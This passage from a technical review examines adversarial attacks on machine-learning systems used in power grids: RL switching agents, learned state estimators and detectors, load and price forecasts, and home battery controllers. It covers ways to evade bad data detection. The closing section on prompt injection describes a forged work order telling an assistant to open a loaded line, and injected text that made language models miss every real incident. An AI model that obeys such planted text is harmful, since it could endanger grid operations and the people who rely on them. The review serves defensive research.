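A later study by Tjhay and colleagues found a topology agent that was much harder to mislead. They tested a ready-made agent from Grid2Op on the 14-bus grid, over 35 episodes of up to four weeks each. An attacker who estimated gradients and changed the inputs by up to 10% at every step altered fewer than two decisions per thousand, and the agent kept more than 90% of its reward and survival time. Random failures, in which single readings were missing or wrong, altered 6 to 34 decisions per thousand, depending on how often they occurred.

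Tjhay and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train an attacker to choose when and how to interfere. It reduced the agent's reward and survival time to less than 30% of their normal values. Timing probably contributed, since a false reading matters most when the agent has to act. But this attacker could also replace readings with zero or a very large number, so the experiment does not show how much it could have achieved with changes of at most 10%. Bad data detection would also find a reading of zero on a busy line much more easily than a change that small.

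### Attacks that obey the grid's equations

In *Physics-Constrained Vulnerability Assessment of Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based SCOPF* (security-constrained optimal power flow), Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2023) required the false readings to satisfy the grid's nonlinear equations and pass bad data detection. Their attack is targeted, meaning the attacker tries to make the agent take a particular wrong action. They tested it on winning agents from the L2RPN competitions at IJCNN in 2019 and at WCCI and NeurIPS in 2020.

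Checking every equation for every candidate would slow the search, so Zeng and colleagues design a function that constructs the candidates and removes the need for separate constraints. One way to do this is to start from a false state, as in classical false data injection. Every candidate then passes the consistency test, and the attacker can concentrate on misleading the agent.

Zhang and colleagues report that the agents lost more than 10% of their reward on average across the altered states, with each state weighted by its likelihood. This figure does not measure how much sooner a blackout would come. The loss is smaller than the 32.1% in Zheng and colleagues' study, but the agents and tasks differ, so the gap does not reliably measure how much the equations protect the grid. The result shows that competition winners can be vulnerable even to changes that an operator's standard check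 would accept. *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Emergency Control* (2022) describes related attacks on agents that disconnect customers to stabilise voltage.

### The assumption that 10% goes unnoticed

Tjhay and colleagues took their 10% limit from Zheng and colleagues, whom they cite as stating that AC state estimation cannot detect changes up to this size. This is wrong as a general rule, because whether a change passes the residual test depends on how consistent it is and how accurate the meters are, not on a fixed percentage.

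The table shows the test applied to the three-substation network, with true readings of (0.10, 0.05, 0.05) and the same alarm threshold of 3.84. No reading is changed by more than 10%.

| Change of 10% | Added to the readings | ‖r‖²/σ² if σ = 0.005 | ‖r‖²/σ² if σ = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three readings raised | (0.01, 0.005, 0.005) | 0 | 0 |
| Only the first raised | (0.01, 0, 0) | 1.3 | 8.3 |
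| First raised, the others lowered | (0.01, −0.005, −0.005) | 5.3 | 33.3 |

Raising all three readings together always passes the residual test, and would still pass at 50%. Raising only the first passes with the less accurate meters but not with the better ones. Raising the first and lowering the others sets off the alarm with either set of meters. The AC equations are more complicated, but the test works the same way.

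In a larger network, more readings have to agree, so changes that ignore the network equations are easier to detect. Suppose every meter is accurate to 1% and an attacker randomly raises or lowers each reading by 10%. The value of ‖r‖²/σ² would then average about a hundred times its normal level. The changes made by a gradient attack are not random, but nothing in the method makes them satisfy the network equations.

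If the assumption fails, Zheng and colleagues' 32.1% is a less certain estimate of what an attacker could do through the meters, because some of the changes might set off an alarm. The weak effect of Tjhay and colleagues' gradient attack is then somewhat more reassuring, because that attack achieved little even with more freedom than a real attacker might have. Neither point applies to an attacker who builds consistent changes, as Zeng and colleagues did.

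The attacker's point of entry also matters. Tjhay and colleagues describe an attacker who intercepts the agent's input. If the agent reads the state estimator's output, the residual test never examines these changes because they are made after it. The attacker could then exceed 10%, but would need access to a connection inside the control centre. The test also does not protect inputs that are not measurements, such as the thermal limits and the time of day in Zheng and colleagues' study. Operators would have to check the limits against stored values and the time against a second clock.

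### Newer agents and larger grids

Recent agents plan ahead more or have additional safeguards. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) applies an approach inspired by AlphaZero, a game-playing program that combines a trained neural network with a search through possible future moves. Such a search could reject an action whose bad consequences appear a few steps later. But if it starts from a false observation, it plans for the wrong grid state. The attacks described so far targeted other kinds of agent, so it is unclear how much the search would help.

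*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) adds a safety check that simulates each of the agent's actions one step ahead before it takes effect. If any line would exceed its limit, the check substitutes the closest permitted action. On the 14-bus grid, an agent with this check survived an average of 188 steps out of 200 in normal conditions, compared with 164 without it. After forced line outages, the unprotected agent failed within 50 steps on average, while the full system, which also splits the agent's decisions into two levels, reached the end of the episode.

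Malik also ran the system on a larger grid without retraining it. He describes this grid as having 118 buses in one passage and 59 lines in another, but 59 lines cannot connect 118 buses. The number of lines matches the 36-substation grid that Pan and colleagues used, so the test grid was probably no larger than theirs. The disturbances were line outages, and the agent received correct observations throughout, so the results provide little evidence about attacks on its observations.

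Real operators may also have less complete data than these simulations provide. *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Congestion Management in Low-Voltage Grids* (2026) criticises the common assumption that an agent can observe the grid's full state, and warns that measurement errors and inaccurate grid models could make agents unreliable. Local networks usually have few meters, so there would also be fewer readings to check a false one against.

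### What a check of the proposed action would catch

Tjhay and colleagues expect a dispatcher to approve each of the agent's recommendations. In their attacks and those of Chen and colleagues, however, the agent's actions took effect without approval. The results therefore apply to an autonomous agent, and a dispatcher might have prevented some of the losses.

A simulation is most useful if the attacker has falsified only the agent's copy of the data. Suppose a line with a limit of 100 megawatts carries 99, but the agent's input shows 90. The agent proposes a switching action that would add 5. A simulation that starts from the correct state estimate predicts 104 megawatts, and the dispatcher can reject the action. If the attacker has also falsified the state estimate to show 90, the simulation predicts 95 and the action looks safe. Malik correctly describes his check as independent of the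 agent's quality, but it still depends on accurate observations.

Some bad actions are easy to catch even when the power flow data is false. Whether an action would cut off part of the network depends on the switch positions, so a simulation would reveal the disconnection unless the attacker had also falsified those positions. A dispatcher who knows the area may also question an unusual switching plan that solves no visible problem.

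A dispatcher's approval helps least when the attack makes the agent do nothing. If false readings hide an overload, the agent makes no recommendation and the dispatcher has nothing to review. The N-1 programs could still raise an alarm, but only if the attacker has not changed their data. A check that looks one step ahead, like Malik's, can also pass an action that keeps every line within its limits for the next five minutes but leaves the grid unable to withstand the loss of a line. An N-1 study of the proposed topology would reveal that if its data were correct.

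## Attacks on learned state estimation and its detectors

A check of a proposed switching action can only be as accurate as the state estimate it starts from. Researchers have proposed using trained models both to estimate the state and to detect false data. A learned estimator calculates the voltages and angles, either in place of least squares or together with it. A learned detector searches the readings for false data that the residual test would miss. A successful attack on the estimator gives the operator a wrong estimate of the grid's state, while a successful attack on the detector does harm only if the attacker also supplies false data for it to miss.

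### Why operators might replace least squares

Least squares suits transmission networks, which usually have more readings than unknowns and carry nearly equal loads on their three phases. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks* (Sayghe, Hu and colleagues, 2020) contrasts these with distribution networks, which carry power from the transmission grid to homes and businesses. Distribution networks have few meters, and their readings often arrive 15 minutes or more apart and may not be synchronized. Their phases also carry unequal loads, so the calculation must treat each phase separately.

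When there are fewer readings than unknowns, many states fit the readings equally well, so least squares has no unique solution. Operators fill the gap with pseudo-measurements, which are estimates based on forecasts or past consumption. *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Based State Estimation in Power Distribution Systems* (Afrin and Ardakanian, 2023) describes two more difficulties. The electrical properties of distribution lines can make the nonlinear equations so sensitive that the solver converges slowly. Most distribution companies also lack the network model needed to write the equations.

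A neural network can learn the relationship between readings and states from examples, but the examples have to include the true states. Afrin and Ardakanian suggest calculating those states by solving the power-flow equations for past loads, which still requires a network model.

Speed is a limited reason to use learned state estimation. *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (Liu, Wu and Liu, 2026) reports solving the full AC equations for a simulated 118-bus grid by least squares in 45.5 milliseconds on a single processor thread. SCADA readings arrive only every few seconds, so a faster method would gain the operator little on a grid of this size. A national grid has many more buses and takes longer.

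Some researchers still estimate the state with least squares and use a neural network only to produce pseudo-measurements or choose the solver's starting point. An attack on the starting point would probably do little harm, because a solver that converges will normally reach the same answer from any reasonable start. False pseudo-measurements would affect the answer, but operators usually give pseudo-measurements less weight than real readings. Estimation is most exposed when the network's output is itself the estimate, as in the system Afrin and Ardakanian attacked.

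### An attack on a learned estimator

Their target was an estimator that combines the outputs of three deep neural networks. They chose it because it had outperformed several other learned estimators and because earlier work had found such combinations harder to mislead. They used a year of consumption data from US apartments to simulate a distribution network with 33 buses, 32 of which each supplied a local network of 55 loads. Every 15 minutes, the estimator received 192 consumption totals from smart meters and 18 voltage readings from six phasor measurement units, which are precise, synchronised instruments. From these 210 readings, it calculated 162 unknown voltages and angles.

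In Afrin and Ardakanian's attack, the attacker knows neither the estimator's design nor the layout of the network. They consider it more practical than classical false data injection, which usually requires the layout. But their attacker can read and change every input and can also read the estimator's output, which requires an insider at the utility's data centre or an intruder who has broken into it. The attacker also has about 144 days of data to train a substitute model. Afrin and Ardakanian leave the case of an attacker who controls only a few sensors to future work. *False Data Injection Attacks on Data-Driven Algorithms in Smart Grids* finds that other research also commonly assumes that attackers can alter the data, often without explaining how.

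Afrin and Ardakanian tested a plain gradient-sign attack and a detection-aware version that avoids changing the readings most likely to set off the residual test. They set the strength of each attack so that at least 95% of the altered sets of readings passed the test. Under that constraint, the detection-aware version could make changes almost three times as large as the plain attack could.

They also attacked two other learned estimators: a convolutional network, a type common in image recognition, and a nearest-neighbour method, which looks up the most similar past readings. The ranges in the table cover several substitute models, none of them identical to the target.

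| Estimator | Error, no attack | Error, plain attack | Error, detection-aware attack | Voltages judged correctly, no attack | Voltages judged correctly, detection-aware attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three combined networks | 0.00003 | 0.12–0.31 | 0.22–0.70 | 99.99% | 36–71% |
| Convolutional network | 0.003 | 0.03–0.04 | 0.04–0.05 | 97.16% | 71–75% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.0008 | 0.03–0.11 | 0.09–0.23 | 99.49% | 31–72% |

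The error is the root-mean-square difference between the estimated and true states, over voltages and angles together, and the paper gives no unit for it. A voltage counts as judged correctly if its estimated and true values are both within 5% of nominal or both outside that range.

The estimator with the smallest error in normal use had the largest error under attack. The plain attack multiplied its error by at least 4,000, compared with 10 to 13 for the convolutional network. The factor is so large partly because the estimator's error without an attack was unrealistically small. Afrin and Ardakanian varied the household loads at random, but they do not mention adding noise to the meter readings. As in the three-substation example, an estimator trained on noise-free readings can learn to depend on tiny inconsistencies between them. Noisy training data would probably have made the estimator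 less accurate in normal use but harder to mislead. The paper reports no test with random changes of the same size, so it is unclear how much of the added error required a skilled attacker.

The residual test in this experiment was also unusually lenient. The standard test compares each discrepancy with the meter's typical error, but Afrin and Ardakanian compared it with how much the reading varied over a day. Suppose a neighbourhood's consumption has a standard deviation of 10 kilowatts over the day, and the meter's error has a standard deviation of 0.5 kilowatts. A discrepancy of 5 kilowatts would add 0.25 to the total for all readings in their test, and 100 in the standard test. Their threshold for that total was about 65, so this one reading would set off the alarm in the standard test. Some extra tolerance is justified because figures added up from smart meters ignore losses in the wires,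 but hardly this much. The 95% pass rate is therefore weak evidence that the attack would get past a real operator's bad data detection.

### From a false estimate to a wrong voltage

Distribution companies can use estimates to control the voltage where they have no voltmeter. About a quarter of the voltages in the simulated network were outside the 5% limits before Afrin and Ardakanian added any voltage control. Without an attack, the estimator identified nearly all of these violations. Under the detection-aware attack, it missed a third of them and raised false alarms for 27% of the voltages within the limits. The plain attack caused false alarms for 24% of the voltages within the limits but hid only 8% of the violations. Both attacks used the least effective of the four substitute models, so a different choice could have done more damage.

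An estimate with a smaller error can lead to a worse decision. If the lower limit is 0.95 and the true voltage is 0.93, an estimate of 0.85 still gives the right warning. But if the true voltage is 0.955, an estimate of 0.945 gives a false alarm, even though the error is much smaller. This helps explain why the nearest-neighbour method classified voltages about as badly as the combined networks despite its smaller errors.

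Afrin and Ardakanian then added a transformer with a tap changer, a device that raises or lowers the voltage in steps. The tap changer responded to the estimated voltage at one bus. They simulated a single day and started the attack after an hour.

| Attack | Unnecessary tap changes | Voltage violations caused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Plain | 13 | 0 |
| Detection-aware | 74 | 23 |

Without an attack, one tap change in the early morning was enough for the whole day. Unnecessary changes wear out the equipment. The attack also occasionally left the voltage at the controlled bus too low, even though the controller fell back on the last accepted estimate whenever the residual test raised an alarm. These harms are real but far less serious than a blackout, and they depend on the controller having no voltage reading of its own. A voltmeter wired directly to the tap changer would have made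 the false estimate irrelevant.

### The detector's attacker has conflicting aims

Engineers add learned detectors because the residual test cannot find false readings that satisfy the network's equations. Older statistical detectors compare new readings with past ones, but Sayghe and colleagues report that these detectors often fail if the false readings follow the same distribution as genuine ones, for example because the attacker has replayed old readings. A neural network can learn to recognize more complicated patterns, such as a combination of flows that is physically possible but unusual.

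An attacker who faces both checks must satisfy the equations, make the readings look ordinary to the detector and move the estimate far enough to mislead the operator. The three-substation network shows how these aims conflict. Suppose the attacker wants to raise the estimated angle at B by 0.02 and the meter errors have a standard deviation of 0.002. A simple learned detector adds the change in the first reading, half the change in the second and the change in the third, and raises an alarm if the total exceeds 0.02. As before, the residual alarm goes off above 3.84.

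| Added to the readings | ‖r‖²/σ² | Detector's total | Error in the angle at B | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.02, 0, 0.02) | 0 | 0.04 | 0.020 | Detector |
| (0.015, −0.005, 0.015) | 2.1 | 0.0275 | 0.013 | Detector |
| (0.01, −0.01, 0.01) | 8.3 | 0.015 | 0.007 | Residual test |
| (0.01, 0, 0.01) | 0 | 0.02 | 0.010 | None |
| (0.02, 0.04, −0.02) | 0 | 0.02 | 0.020 | None |

The change in the first row is ordinary false data injection, which passes the residual test but is caught by the detector. A gradient-sign attack would then lower all three readings by the same amount, because that reduces the detector's total fastest for a given limit on the change to each reading. Lowering them by 0.005 is too little to avoid the detector, and lowering them by 0.01 triggers the residual test. No amount in between works either, because the residual test is triggered at about 0.0068 and the detector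 stops flagging the readings only at 0.008.

The attacker can avoid both alarms with consistent changes, but these limit what the attack can achieve. The change (0.01, 0, 0.01) produces only half the intended error. The last change in the table produces the full error at B but also raises the estimated angle at C by 0.04. The flow from B to C then appears to fall instead of rising, so this change cannot fake an overload on that line.

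The *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* uses an experiment to compare image classifiers with false-data detectors. In this experiment, the gradient-sign method's success rate against the detector stayed low as the residual grew, and the attack set off the residual alarm before it became effective.

This seems to contradict Afrin and Ardakanian, who used the same basic method to alter readings that passed the residual test at least 95% of the time. Their lenient test probably explains much of the difference. Their attacker also had an easier task, since any wrong estimate counted as a success, whereas someone attacking a detector starts with false data and has to hide them without losing their effect.

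Methods designed for power grids do better because they add consistent changes to false data that already pass the residual test. Afrin and Ardakanian cite one such attack on DC state estimation, which showed promise against both the residual test and a neural detector when the attacker had full knowledge, but performed poorly as a black-box attack. *ADMM-Based Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks Against Multi-Label Locational Detection* (2026) extends the idea to detectors that identify which measurements are false, and proposes two attacks that aim to keep the attacker's additional costs low.

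The technical report also describes a measure of how much of the original attack remains after these extra changes, where a value near one means that the intended error is largely intact. In the studies it reviews, attacks that deceived the detector more often generally had lower values. A success rate based only on missed alarms can therefore overstate the danger. If an attacker must give up nine tenths of the intended error to pass both checks, the remaining tenth might do no more harm than an ordinary faulty meter.

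### A detector attacked with limited information

In *HKD-ACPA*, someone has cut transmission lines or altered their electrical properties and has blocked the readings from the surrounding area. The detector has to identify the damaged lines from the remaining readings. The attacker has only local measurements and the detector's past outputs. To cause errors, the attacker falsifies up to nine readings at neighbouring buses, generally by no more than 25% each.

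| Test grid and false data | F1 score | Damaged lines missed | False alarms on intact lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 buses, none | 0.77 | 30% | 5% |
| 30 buses, random changes | 0.72 | 29% | 18% |
| 30 buses, attack | 0.52 | 44% | 50% |
| 118 buses, none | 0.75 | 25% | 30% |
| 118 buses, random changes | 0.71 | 26% | 35% |
| 118 buses, attack | 0.63 | 33% | 42% |

The attack reduced the F1 score almost five times as much as random changes did on the smaller grid, and more than three times as much on the larger. It also did slightly better than two methods that query the detector during the attack, so blocking queries would have given this detector little protection. Those methods overtook it only on the smaller grid, when the attacker could change 12 or more readings.

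Even without false data, the detector was unreliable, finding every damaged line in only 258 of 1,000 test cases on the smaller grid and 408 on the larger. The false data hid at least one damaged line in 74% and 46% of those cases, respectively. The experiments use the DC approximation, and the paper reports no result for a residual test. It recommends checking the data against the power-flow equations, which might well have caught the attack's changes of up to 25% in a few separate readings. Because the attacker has already damaged the lines, deceiving the detector mainly delays the repair.

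### Generated data without natural noise

Attackers can also use a trained model to produce the false data. Liu and colleagues consider an attacker who intercepts the readings on their way to the control centre and replaces them with the model's output. The attacker does not need the network's equations, because the model learns from past genuine readings which combinations are consistent.

Liu and colleagues tested three such data generators on simulated 14-bus and 118-bus grids with the full AC equations. The usual residual test flagged 1 to 5% of the generated data, about the same rate at which it flagged genuine readings. They also tested three learned detectors trained on classical false data injection, which the detectors recognised with F1 scores of at least 0.96. On the generated data, one detector scored zero in all six tests and another scored zero in four. The best detector scored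 between 0.52 and 0.69.

The generated readings were flawed in a different way, because they fitted the network's equations too well. Genuine readings contain meter noise, and least squares leaves part of it in the residual r. With m readings and n unknowns, ‖r‖²/σ² should average about m − n. The 14-bus grid had 68 readings and 27 unknowns, so the expected average was about 41. The median was 40.2 for genuine readings, but between 1.9 and 10.0 for readings from the three generators. On the 118-bus grid, the median was 354.7 for genuine readings and between 8.0 and 16.0 for generated ones.

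The noise disappears because training minimizes the squared difference between the model's output and real readings. The best output is then the average of all the readings that could go with a given input, and noise that the model cannot predict averages out.

The usual test raises an alarm only if the residual is too large. Liu and colleagues added a lower threshold and set both thresholds from genuine readings. This two-sided test detected 89 to 93% of the generated data on the 14-bus grid and 99% on the 118-bus grid, with false alarms on about 4% of genuine readings. It uses the residual that the control centre already calculates and needs no trained model or examples of attacks.

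The two-sided test works only if there are many more readings than unknowns. In the three-substation network, m − n is 1, and ordinary noise gives a value below 0.1 about a quarter of the time, so a low value is hardly suspicious. If m − n is 41, a value below 4.1 practically never occurs by chance. The test would help least in distribution networks with few meters, where the case for a learned estimator is strongest.

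The detection rate also depends on the type of noise. The main tests assumed independent, normally distributed meter errors. In a further test, the rate fell from almost 100% to between 76 and 88% with other distributions, and to 70% with correlated errors. Liu and colleagues do not consider attackers who know about the lower threshold and adapt to it, but they did examine whether an attacker could stop training a generator before its output became too smooth. For two of the generators, the two-sided test still detected at least 73% of the false data at every training stage where the usual test caught 6% or less.

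A detector trained on residuals instead of raw measurements can also recognize attacks by their missing noise. Changes in demand affect the raw measurements much more than meter errors do, so they hide the difference. Liu and colleagues trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier, on 100 genuine and 100 generated examples. Its average F1 score was 0.67 with raw measurements and 0.99 with residuals. Outlier detectors found at most 6% of the attacks even with residuals, because they flag unusually large deviations and the attacks' deviations were unusually small.

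### Would the classical method have held?

Afrin and Ardakanian did not test least squares on the altered readings, although their simulated network seems to have allowed it, since it had more readings than unknowns and their residual test already needed a model of the network. Least squares would not have set off more alarms under the same test. It finds the state with the smallest weighted residual, so any readings that pass the test with another estimate also pass with the least-squares estimate. That estimate would probably have moved less than the learned one, because least squares partly cancels inconsistent changes, whereas the learned estimator seems to have amplified them. A weakness in the trained model is therefore likely, but the experiment does not measure it.

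Without a learned estimator, a utility with too few meters on a real distribution network might have no estimate at all. It would then have no false voltages to act on, but it would also miss the genuine violations that the estimator finds in normal use.

For detectors, the answer depends on the kind of false data.

| False data | Residual test | Learned detector |
|---|---|---|
| Classical false data injection | Misses them | Finds nearly all of them in Liu and colleagues' tests, after training on such data |
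| Gradient-sign changes strong enough to deceive the detector | Finds them, according to the technical report | Misses them |
| Consistent changes aimed at the detector | Misses them | Can miss them, often at some cost to the attacker's aim |
| Readings generated from past data | The usual test misses them; the two-sided test finds 89 to 99% | Unreliable after training on classical false data |

The residual test still works where the learned detector fails in the second case and, if a lower threshold is added to flag residuals that are too small, in the fourth. But it cannot replace the detector, because classical false data injection leaves the genuine meter noise in place, so the residual is neither too large nor too small. Replayed readings also contain real noise and would pass the two-sided test as long as the network's layout had not changed.

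*HKD-ACPA* does not compare its learned detector with any conventional method for finding damaged lines, so it is unclear whether such a method would have performed better with the missing and falsified readings. In other attacks, only the attacker uses a trained model. Afrin and Ardakanian cite two studies in which attackers used learned methods to produce false data against conventional state estimators.

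## Models fed with data from outside the control centre

In the state estimation experiments, the attacker usually had to alter readings on their way to the control centre or inside it. Some trained models also use data from outside the operator's network. A load forecast needs temperatures from a weather service, a factory's scheduling program needs a price forecast, a home battery's controller reads owner-maintained devices, and a language model may read documents from suppliers or the public. An attacker may be able to falsify these inputs without entering the operator's network.

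To falsify outside data such as a weather feed, an attacker still has to break into the company that supplies it, work there, or intercept the data on its way to the customer. An encrypted connection prevents changes on the way but not at the source. The grid operator cannot secure the supplier's computers, and one false value there can reach every customer who uses the feed.

### False temperatures in a load forecast

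Forecasting models normally take their weather data from outside services, as *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (2019) points out. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019) tested what an attacker could do by changing only the temperature data. They also simulated how a grid operator would act on the false forecast, whereas the office-block experiment by Chen, Tan and Deka stopped at the forecast error.

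Researchers trained three types of neural network to forecast hourly demand in Switzerland, which is usually between 6,500 and 9,500 megawatts. The attacker does not know the model's parameters, so either trains a substitute model or estimates the gradient by querying the real one. The table gives the average forecast error when the attacker changes each temperature input by at most 4°F (2.2°C).

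| Forecasting model | No attack | Attack with a substitute | Attack with queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network | 1.68% | 12.72% | 13.09% |
| Recurrent network | 1.58% | 9.82% | 11.68% |
| LSTM (a recurrent network with longer memory) | 1.51% | 9.04% | 11.87% |

The substitute was trained on the same data as the real model, which is the best case for the attacker. An outsider could collect similar data, because the demand data came from a public European database and the weather data from a commercial service. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller or different dataset could weaken the attack. Querying the real model would be realistic mainly if the operator buys its forecasts from a company that sells them as a service.

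The weather data in the test were day-ahead forecasts, so the error of about 1.6% without an attack already includes the weather service's ordinary mistakes. This suggests that most of the added error came from the direction of the changes. A change of 1°F moved the load forecast by more than 500 megawatts in some hours, or at least 5% of demand. Real demand is unlikely to depend so strongly on such a small change in temperature. The networks had probably learned an exaggerated response to certain temperature patterns, which would be a weakness in the models as well as in the weather feed.

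To estimate the consequences, Chen and colleagues simulated seven power plants with a total capacity of 11,900 megawatts and a reserve of 3% of forecast demand. A program used the forecast to decide a day ahead which plants to start, then adjusted their output to match actual demand. When the attacker raised the forecast, the program started more plants than necessary. On some days this apparently added four to five times the normal hourly cost of $72,000, or about a fifth of a normal day's cost.

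Lowering the forecast did more harm, because too few plants were running to meet demand. The simulated operator had to disconnect some customers on 19 of 70 days under the substitute attack and on 22 under the query attack. In one case, a 1,500-megawatt plant stayed off and demand exceeded the forecast by more than 1,000 megawatts, far more than the reserve could cover. On at least 60 of the 70 days, demand also changed faster than the running plants could adjust their output.

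These figures probably overstate the danger to a real grid. The simulated operator had no imports and could not start another plant after the day-ahead decision. Real operators update their forecasts during the day and would see demand exceeding them. Chen and colleagues give no comparable figures for days with an unaltered forecast, so it is unclear how many of the problems came from the small set of plants.

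### Price forecasts and demand response

In demand response, consumers shift their electricity use to cheaper hours. A factory that does this relies on a price forecast, which it could ignore if it ran at constant power. This exposes the factory to a new kind of attack, but it may still be better off than if it had never adjusted its production.

Kortmann and Cramer measured this trade-off in *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* They trained a convolutional network to predict the next day's 24 hourly prices on the German market from the previous day's prices and forecasts of demand, wind power and solar power. A conventional optimisation program then chose the cheapest production schedule. The attacker knew the network's parameters and altered its inputs in ten small gradient steps.

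The untargeted attack pushes the price forecast as far as possible from its original value. The targeted attack tries to reverse the daily pattern, so that expensive hours look cheap. If μ is the day's average forecast price, it replaces each price y with the target

μ − 3(y − μ)

A price 10 euros above average therefore gets a target 30 euros below it. The untargeted attack caused forecast errors two to three times as large, but the targeted attack cost the factory more.

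The reason lies in how the factory uses the forecast. If Pₜ is the price and pₜ the energy used in hour t, the factory minimises the sum of Pₜpₜ while using a fixed total E over the day. An attack that adds the same amount k to every price changes this sum to

Σ(Pₜ + k)pₜ = ΣPₜpₜ + kE

The term kE is the same for every schedule, so the cheapest schedule stays the cheapest. For example, a factory has to use 2 megawatt-hours in each of two hours, which it can choose from four hours with true prices of 60, 66, 74 and 80 euros.

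| Forecast prices | Average error | Hours chosen | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 66, 74, 80 | €0 | First and second | €252 |
| 30, 36, 44, 50 | €30 | First and second | €252 |
| 74, 72, 68, 66 | €10 | Third and fourth | €308 |

The second forecast has three times the error of the third but does no harm, because it still ranks the hours correctly.

Kortmann and Cramer applied the attacks to models of four industrial processes for November 2024. An attack strength (ε) of 1 is roughly one standard deviation of an input. The table gives the savings from demand response and the share of those savings left under the targeted attack, calculated from the paper's cost figures.

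| Process | Saving without attack | Share left, ε = 0.1 | Share left, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | €81,000 | 96% | 25% |
| Chlorine and caustic soda | €9,000 | 93% | 11% |
| Aluminium | €305,000 | 94% | −32% |
| Hydrogen | €896,000 | 95% | 12% |

They consider 0.1 the strongest attack that a person might overlook, and conclude that demand response keeps over 90% of its financial advantage under such attacks. At 0.5, the aluminium plant would have done better to run at constant power. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the 0.1 limit, which they chose by looking at graphs of the altered inputs for a single day. A factory that sends forecasts straight to its scheduling program may have nobody looking at such graphs. On the other hand, the attacker had full knowledge of the model, which would be hard to obtain.

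The effect of an attack also depends on the season. In winter, the strongest attack reduced the savings of a flexible example process to about zero. In summer, the process still saved money under the same attack because solar power creates a strong daily price pattern.

The study measures the factory's costs, not peak demand or the effect on the grid, but its parameters give an idea of the scale. The aluminium plant can vary its consumption between 67.5 and 112.5 megawatts, so a completely reversed schedule could add up to 45 megawatts in an expensive hour. That is little for a national grid, although the effect would multiply if many factories used the same false forecast.

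### Agents that control batteries in buildings

Many small consumers could also add up to a large load. Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah (2024), in *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, attacked an agent that controls the battery of one simulated home. Each hour, the agent reads 31 values, including the weather, electricity prices, the home's consumption and the battery's charge, and decides how much to charge or discharge. The values came from real homes in California. When it was not under attack, the agent reduced the electricity drawn from the grid to 88% of what the home would have used without the agent.

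An untargeted attack changed about 99% of the agent's decisions but raised consumption to only 91–93%, because most of the changes were harmless, such as charging the battery slightly faster. A second attack pushed the agent towards the worst action at each step and raised consumption to 327%, but it altered temperatures by several degrees every hour, which would be easy to notice.

Broda-Milian and colleagues then developed an attack that only tries to make the agent charge when it should discharge, or the reverse. They also reduced the changes until a statistical test could not distinguish the false values from genuine ones. The table gives the increases as percentages of the home's values without an agent.

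| Agent | Increase in consumption | Increase in daily peaks |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, chooses from 20 fixed actions | 2.5 | 6.0 |
| PPO, chooses any charging rate | 10.4 | 9.3 |
| SAC, chooses any charging rate | 8.5 | 27.3 |

PPO and SAC are two common training methods. The agents performed about equally well in normal use, so even under this attack each home probably used less electricity than it would have without an agent. Peaks are a bigger concern, since the attack probably raised peak demand for the SAC agent by more than the agent normally reduces it. The agent that chose from a fixed set of actions was harder to mislead, probably because a small change in its inputs often doesn't change which action ranks highest.

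The attack was also detectable in principle, because the false values looked normal as a group but changed abnormally from one hour to the next. However, a defender would need enough observations to see the difference, and an attacker who wants a single spike in demand might need to falsify only a few values.

In a more realistic experiment, the attacker had only a record of what the agent read and did, and used it to train a substitute. To erase the SAC agent's benefit, the attacker had to make changes about twice as large as the statistical test allowed. For the agent with fixed actions, the changes had to be more than four times as large as the test allowed. Random changes had no significant effect, even when they were larger.

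### How many buildings it would take

Broda-Milian and colleagues expect that an attacker would need many victims, or one very large consumer such as an industrial park, to destabilise a grid. They cite a simulation of the Polish grid in which an attacker who controlled less than 5% of the total load could cause cascading failures by choosing the right moment. They do not calculate how many homes this would require.

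Suppose that a grid supplies 20,000 megawatts and every home battery can charge or discharge at 5 kilowatts. Switching a battery from discharging to charging raises demand by 10 kilowatts, so raising demand by 5% would require 100,000 batteries to switch at once. If the false data reversed only a quarter of the decisions, the attacker would need to target 400,000 batteries. Broda-Milian and colleagues achieved about that rate against the agent with fixed actions, using somewhat larger changes. A smaller rise in demand might be enough if the grid were already close to its limits.

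Falsifying the private readings of 100,000 homes would be a huge task. A shared weather or price feed would be a more practical target, but it contains only some of the 31 values, and the experiment did not test an attack that changed only those. In the Polish simulation, the attacker controlled the appliances directly and did not need to deceive a trained model. An attacker who could take over the batteries would probably also control them directly.

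### Prompt injection

Attackers can also exploit language models, which cannot reliably distinguish instructions from data and may follow text that an attacker has written. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) covers direct prompt injection, in which the attacker writes to the model, as well as the indirect kind described earlier, in which the attacker hides text in a document that the model will read. If the model can use other programs, the injected text may also affect which program it starts and what values it enters.

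In a control centre, the text could be in an equipment description, a supplier's document, a maintenance ticket or a note attached to an alarm. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) gives the example of a forged work order that tells an assistant to open a heavily loaded line to clear an error code. The resulting command would be correctly formatted, so a program that checks only the format would accept it. The forged order might also deceive a person, but a conventional program that only stores or displays it would not act on its contents.

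In *Risks of Practicing Large Language Models in Smart Grid*, Li, Yang and Sun (2024) describe two threats: false input from outsiders, and the extraction of confidential information, usually by insiders. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3. Newer models have since replaced all five.

For the first threat, the models classified 423 news messages by whether they described an incident at a renewable energy plant, and were right in 89 to 94% of cases before the attack. The attacker knew only the system's purpose and the kind of answer it gave, and could not see its output. The attack needed no gradient, substitute model or knowledge of the grid. When the attacker added text calling for the answer "no", all five models missed every real incident. Text calling for "yes" made them report every real incident but also many false ones, and accuracy fell to between 48 and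 59%.

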